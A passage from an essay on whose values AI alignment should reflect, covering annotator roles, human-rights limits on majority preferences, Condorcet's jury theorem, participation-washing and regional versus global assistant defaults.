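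A weakness of this approach is that a researcher or an AI model would have to turn the villager's reply into a principle for an AI judge to apply, and errors could enter both when the principle is written and when it is applied. People may also accept bluntness from an uncle that they would resent from a machine. The enumerator could check for both problems by returning with two recorded answers and playing them in random order, one written to follow the villagers' principles and the other the assistant's usual reply. If the villagers choose the answer based on their principles only about half the time, either the write-up has lost what they meant or they want something different from a machine.

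## Should alignment follow the preferences of everyone?

Suppose 40 annotators in San Francisco happened to pick exactly the answers that a random sample of humanity would have picked. Their data would accurately reflect what people want, but a farmer in Niger might still object that strangers had decided how the resulting assistant would advise her children. Her objection holds if the annotators' role is to decide something on everyone's behalf, but not if it is only to predict what people want.

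### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, so a designer who disagrees with a choice can overrule it. In the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. In the authority model, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne likens such a group to a "mini-legislature". The group needs to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company has to accept its authority.

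| Role of the annotators | Who belongs in the pool | Proportion or variety? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who choose as the designers would | Neither |
| Evidence about the world | People in a position to know | Variety |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of that community | Proportion |
| Authority | A random sample of the population | Proportion, perhaps with extra influence for small minorities |

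Under the extension model, the usual complaint about WEIRD annotators does not apply. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and given that aim, it made sense to hire people who agreed with them. Critics would instead have to question why the researchers' preferences should govern an assistant for everyone.

Making a sample proportional can conflict with making it varied. Suppose that an answer recommends a cheap cooking fuel, and that one person in a hundred has learned from living somewhere that its smoke is poisonous indoors. A proportional sample of 40 people has only a 33% chance of including anyone who knows this, and even if it does, a majority vote would probably ignore the warning. A developer who wants evidence about harm should seek such people out. But if the developer wants to know what share of a population finds a joke offensive, over-recruiting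 one group will distort the result unless weighting corrects for it.

Coyne recommends choosing the role of feedback question by question. A company may set its assistant's tone as it likes, but judging medical accuracy requires people with medical knowledge, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, the only roles left are extension, where the company's own view decides, and authority, where the public has some claim to decide. The question about the job abroad is arguably such a case. A company cannot claim to speak for the public on the basis of feedback from a narrow pool of people.

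### Fair principles without moral agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gave a reason for preferring public authority. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Even if a company discovered the true moral theory, many of its users would therefore remain unconvinced. If it built the theory into a powerful technology anyway, it would impose its values on them, which could become a form of domination. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles people can accept as fair despite their other disagreements.

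Gabriel suggests looking first for principles that traditions already agree on, even if for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, since they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Another method borrows Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and asks what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the parent or the child would probably want advice about the job abroad that takes both people's interests seriously. People could also vote on principles after public discussion, which would add legitimacy because they would have actually endorsed the result.

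None of these methods just adds up preferences, but all of them work badly with a narrow group. Finding out what different traditions agree on requires asking more than one of them, and even the veil of ignorance requires someone to describe the positions that people might occupy. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented. People can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalysed the PRISM data in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found conflicting definitions even of truthfulness, which nearly everyone says they want.

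Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, question whether a company coerces anyone by choosing its assistant's values. If the assistant refuses to order meat, its user can buy the meat elsewhere, and is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. Coercion begins when one assistant becomes the standard way to shop and is very hard to avoid. Steingrüber and Baum therefore see a choice of differently aligned assistants as a safeguard against coercion, whoever sets the values.

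Switching assistants is a good option for a user who has several to choose from, but it helps less when a clinic or school has chosen one for everybody. It also helps only if the alternatives differ. In the YouGov study, the models' English responses mostly reflected the same values, so a devout user could try many of them and find much the same outlook.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two harder problems for democratic methods. Any vote needs rules, such as equal votes for all, and some of the people affected may reject them. Also, whatever everyone accepts may be too vague to guide an assistant. Someone then has to fill in the details, which brings back the question of whose values to use.

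### Popular views that conflict with human rights

In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajikistanis said a man is never justified in beating his wife. An assistant that followed majority opinion in Tajikistan on this would put women there in danger.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether models that lean less towards WEIRD values endorse more views that violate human rights. The researchers put survey questions to five models, all now obsolete, and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. GPT-3.5 leaned most towards WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, a model trained on text in 46 languages, leaned least. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. The researchers checked 150 verdicts under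 the Universal Declaration by hand and found 91% correct.

They report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to give answers that violated human rights. The table gives the share of each model's answers that the judges marked as violations, with the most WEIRD model on the left.

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
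| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

The regional charters matter because a critic could dismiss a test based only on the Universal Declaration as Western. Governments in Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa adopted the three regional charters. The judges marked more than a tenth of every model's answers as violations under those charters too. GPT-4 had the fewest violations under all four charters. But the regional results weaken the link between WEIRD values and respect for rights. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had fewer violations than GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD, under all three regional charters. Even under the Universal Declaration, Qwen and GPT-3.5 had nearly equal numbers of violations.

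Some of the violations are also doubtful. One question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although describing an abuse is different from approving of it. Other answers were plainly discriminatory, but the less WEIRD models weren't the only ones to give them. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Since Zhou and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways, their results can't show the effect of a wider annotator pool.

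The survey answers are better evidence for the objection because they show directly that some popular views conflict with rights. Developers can respond by letting annotators choose only among answers that respect basic rights. Narrowing the pool of annotators is a poor substitute. English law did not recognise rape within marriage until 1991, so a pool of well-educated Londoners in 1980 would not have guaranteed women's rights. Excluding Tajikistanis would also exclude Tajik women, along with the 23% who reject wife-beating outright.

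However, a floor of basic rights leaves most questions open. Gabriel points out that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Both answers about the job abroad respect everyone's basic rights, so the choice between them still depends on whom the developer asks.

### If some moral claims are true everywhere

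Moral universalists hold that at least some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If beating one's wife is wrong, it would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Polling can then seem irrelevant, and a company might do better to consult moral experts.

But a universalist still has to find out which claims are true, and a narrow pool provides weak evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, shows why. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, that falls to about 2%. Adding people therefore helps only when they are more often right than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes.

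People who grew up with the same assumptions are likely to share mistakes. If errors within a culture have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for interviews with neighbours implies that 1,000 annotators from one culture are worth about 10 independent judges. If errors in different cultures are unrelated, 100 annotators drawn equally from ten cultures are worth about 53. The true advantage of sampling several cultures is smaller, because cultures also share mistakes with each other, as when many of them accepted slavery for much of history. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality for this reason.

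Steingrüber and Baum note that supporters of expert rule can use the jury theorem too, by letting only experts vote. That is a fair point, but a panel of philosophers who trained at the same few universities would need members from elsewhere for the same reason that an annotator pool does.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only by the standards of a particular society. A relativist should therefore want a separate sample from each society, because a single global pool would mix incompatible standards. That requires deciding where one society ends and another begins, and national borders are a poor guide because values vary so much within countries such as India. Relativism also provides no universal reason to include people in alignment decisions. If a company's culture approves of leaving those decisions to engineers, a relativist has no outside standard by which to object.

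### Uninformed preferences and low expectations

People's choices can also be poor guides to their own interests. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may come to accept having less than others. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes more generally that preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard, because they may be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating.

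For example, a woman who left school at ten might prefer an answer that tells a girl to stay at home and help her mother. She may value that life, or she may have learned not to expect anything else, and a developer cannot tell which from her choice alone. The developer could instead follow what she would want if she had all the facts, but guessing what that is would replace her values with the developer's. It would be better to tell her what local girls who finish school go on to do, then ask her again. If she changes her mind, she had lacked information. If she does not, she may still be resigned to hardship, but the developer has less reason to assume so.

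The objection applies to comfortable people too, so excluding everyone with uninformed preferences would leave few annotators anywhere. Someone who has always had a pension may underestimate how much an old woman without one depends on her son staying nearby. OpenAI acknowledges that participants in its 2025 survey judged behaviours in isolation, so they could, for example, give a view on erotica without considering children's safety.

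### Consultation without power

Some critics worry more about what happens to participants than about who is missing from the pool. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. They point out that ordinary users already work for AI companies, often without knowing it, when their clicks and corrections improve a product. Consultation can be equally one-sided, as when city planners hold a required public workshop before a building project and then ignore what residents said.

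*Going public* (2023), an interview study at commercial AI labs, reports that most of the staff interviewed felt responsible for avoiding token participation, though for many this did not lead to deeper involvement. Coyne describes a further risk, which might be called "responsibility laundering". If a company says that experts or the public shaped its model but keeps control itself, some of the blame for the model's harms can seem to fall on people who had no power to prevent them.

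A test of power has to look at what the company must do with the answers. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale from 0, where the company decides alone, to 5:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Advises the company, which interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
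| 3 | Writes a rule that the company cannot veto if it is feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically under set conditions, such as the release of a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. In that project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a research model, and Anthropic later used one of the resulting principles in training a model it released. Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 survey seems to belong there too, but it would have reached level 2 if the company had decided beforehand what grounds it would accept for rejecting a proposal.

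A process can have power without being representative, and the reverse. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which is level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes selecting or weighting feedback to correct for who takes part. That could make preference data more representative without giving anyone a say over the instructions, the candidate answers or the decision to release the model. The farmer in Niger needs both power and representation, because a binding vote among San Franciscans would leave her out, and the company could ignore even a perfectly weighted survey that included her.

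Binding decisions can still be bad, and Ovadya and colleagues caution against moving up the scale while participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. Communities can hold useful powers without controlling the whole model. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends that, for high-risk uses, paid community bodies help decide what developers test and how well a model must perform before release, with independent audits and a way to remedy harm. A village panel could, for instance, require an assistant to pass a test of its advice in the local language before a clinic uses it.

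### One default or many

Even a powerful and representative public body would have to decide whether everyone should get the same assistant. Suppose two regions, North and South, have equal populations, and 80% of people in North but only 30% in South prefer answer A to answer B. If a majority vote sets a single global default, A wins by 55% to 45%. If each region votes on its own default, North gets A and South gets B.

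| Default | People who get the answer they prefer | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| One for the world (A) | 55% | 20% of North and 70% of South |
| One for each region | 75% | 20% of North and 30% of South |
| Regional, and one in ten of those who lose out changes the setting | 77.5% | 18% of North and 27% of South |

Regional defaults please more people overall, but they harm the 30% of people in South who prefer A and had it under the global default. They may be religious minorities, dissidents or just young. Counting the people who get their preference also gives every loss equal weight, although a gay teenager who can't get information about his rights loses far more than a user who dislikes the assistant's tone.

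Companies have started to build regional versions of their AI assistants. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia and sets limits that apply everywhere, including bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. Local versions of ChatGPT may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and ChatGPT must tell users when it omits something because the law requires it.

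Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports a harder case, in which OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version for the UAE government. A person who had worked on the project said the country hoped this version would follow the monarchy's political line. The global ChatGPT would remain available there, subject to local law. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so a version for a government's own use may fall outside it. A regional default can therefore represent a region's rulers instead of its people, and detecting the difference requires sampling those people.

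AI companies may not know who loses under their current defaults. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries, and no AI company they spoke to reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

Personal settings need a floor of rights as much as regional defaults do, because an assistant's advice can affect people who didn't choose its settings. The parents in the question about the job abroad, for example, are not the ones using the assistant. Similarly, a husband could set his assistant to value obedience, and his wife would have no say in the setting that shaped its advice about her. Ovadya and colleagues say that most choices should ideally belong to users, but they make an exception for those that seriously affect other people.

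They could also protect minorities within a region, if anyone in South could switch to North's default. But that works only if the choice is private, because the people with the most reason to switch may be afraid to if their government can see who has.
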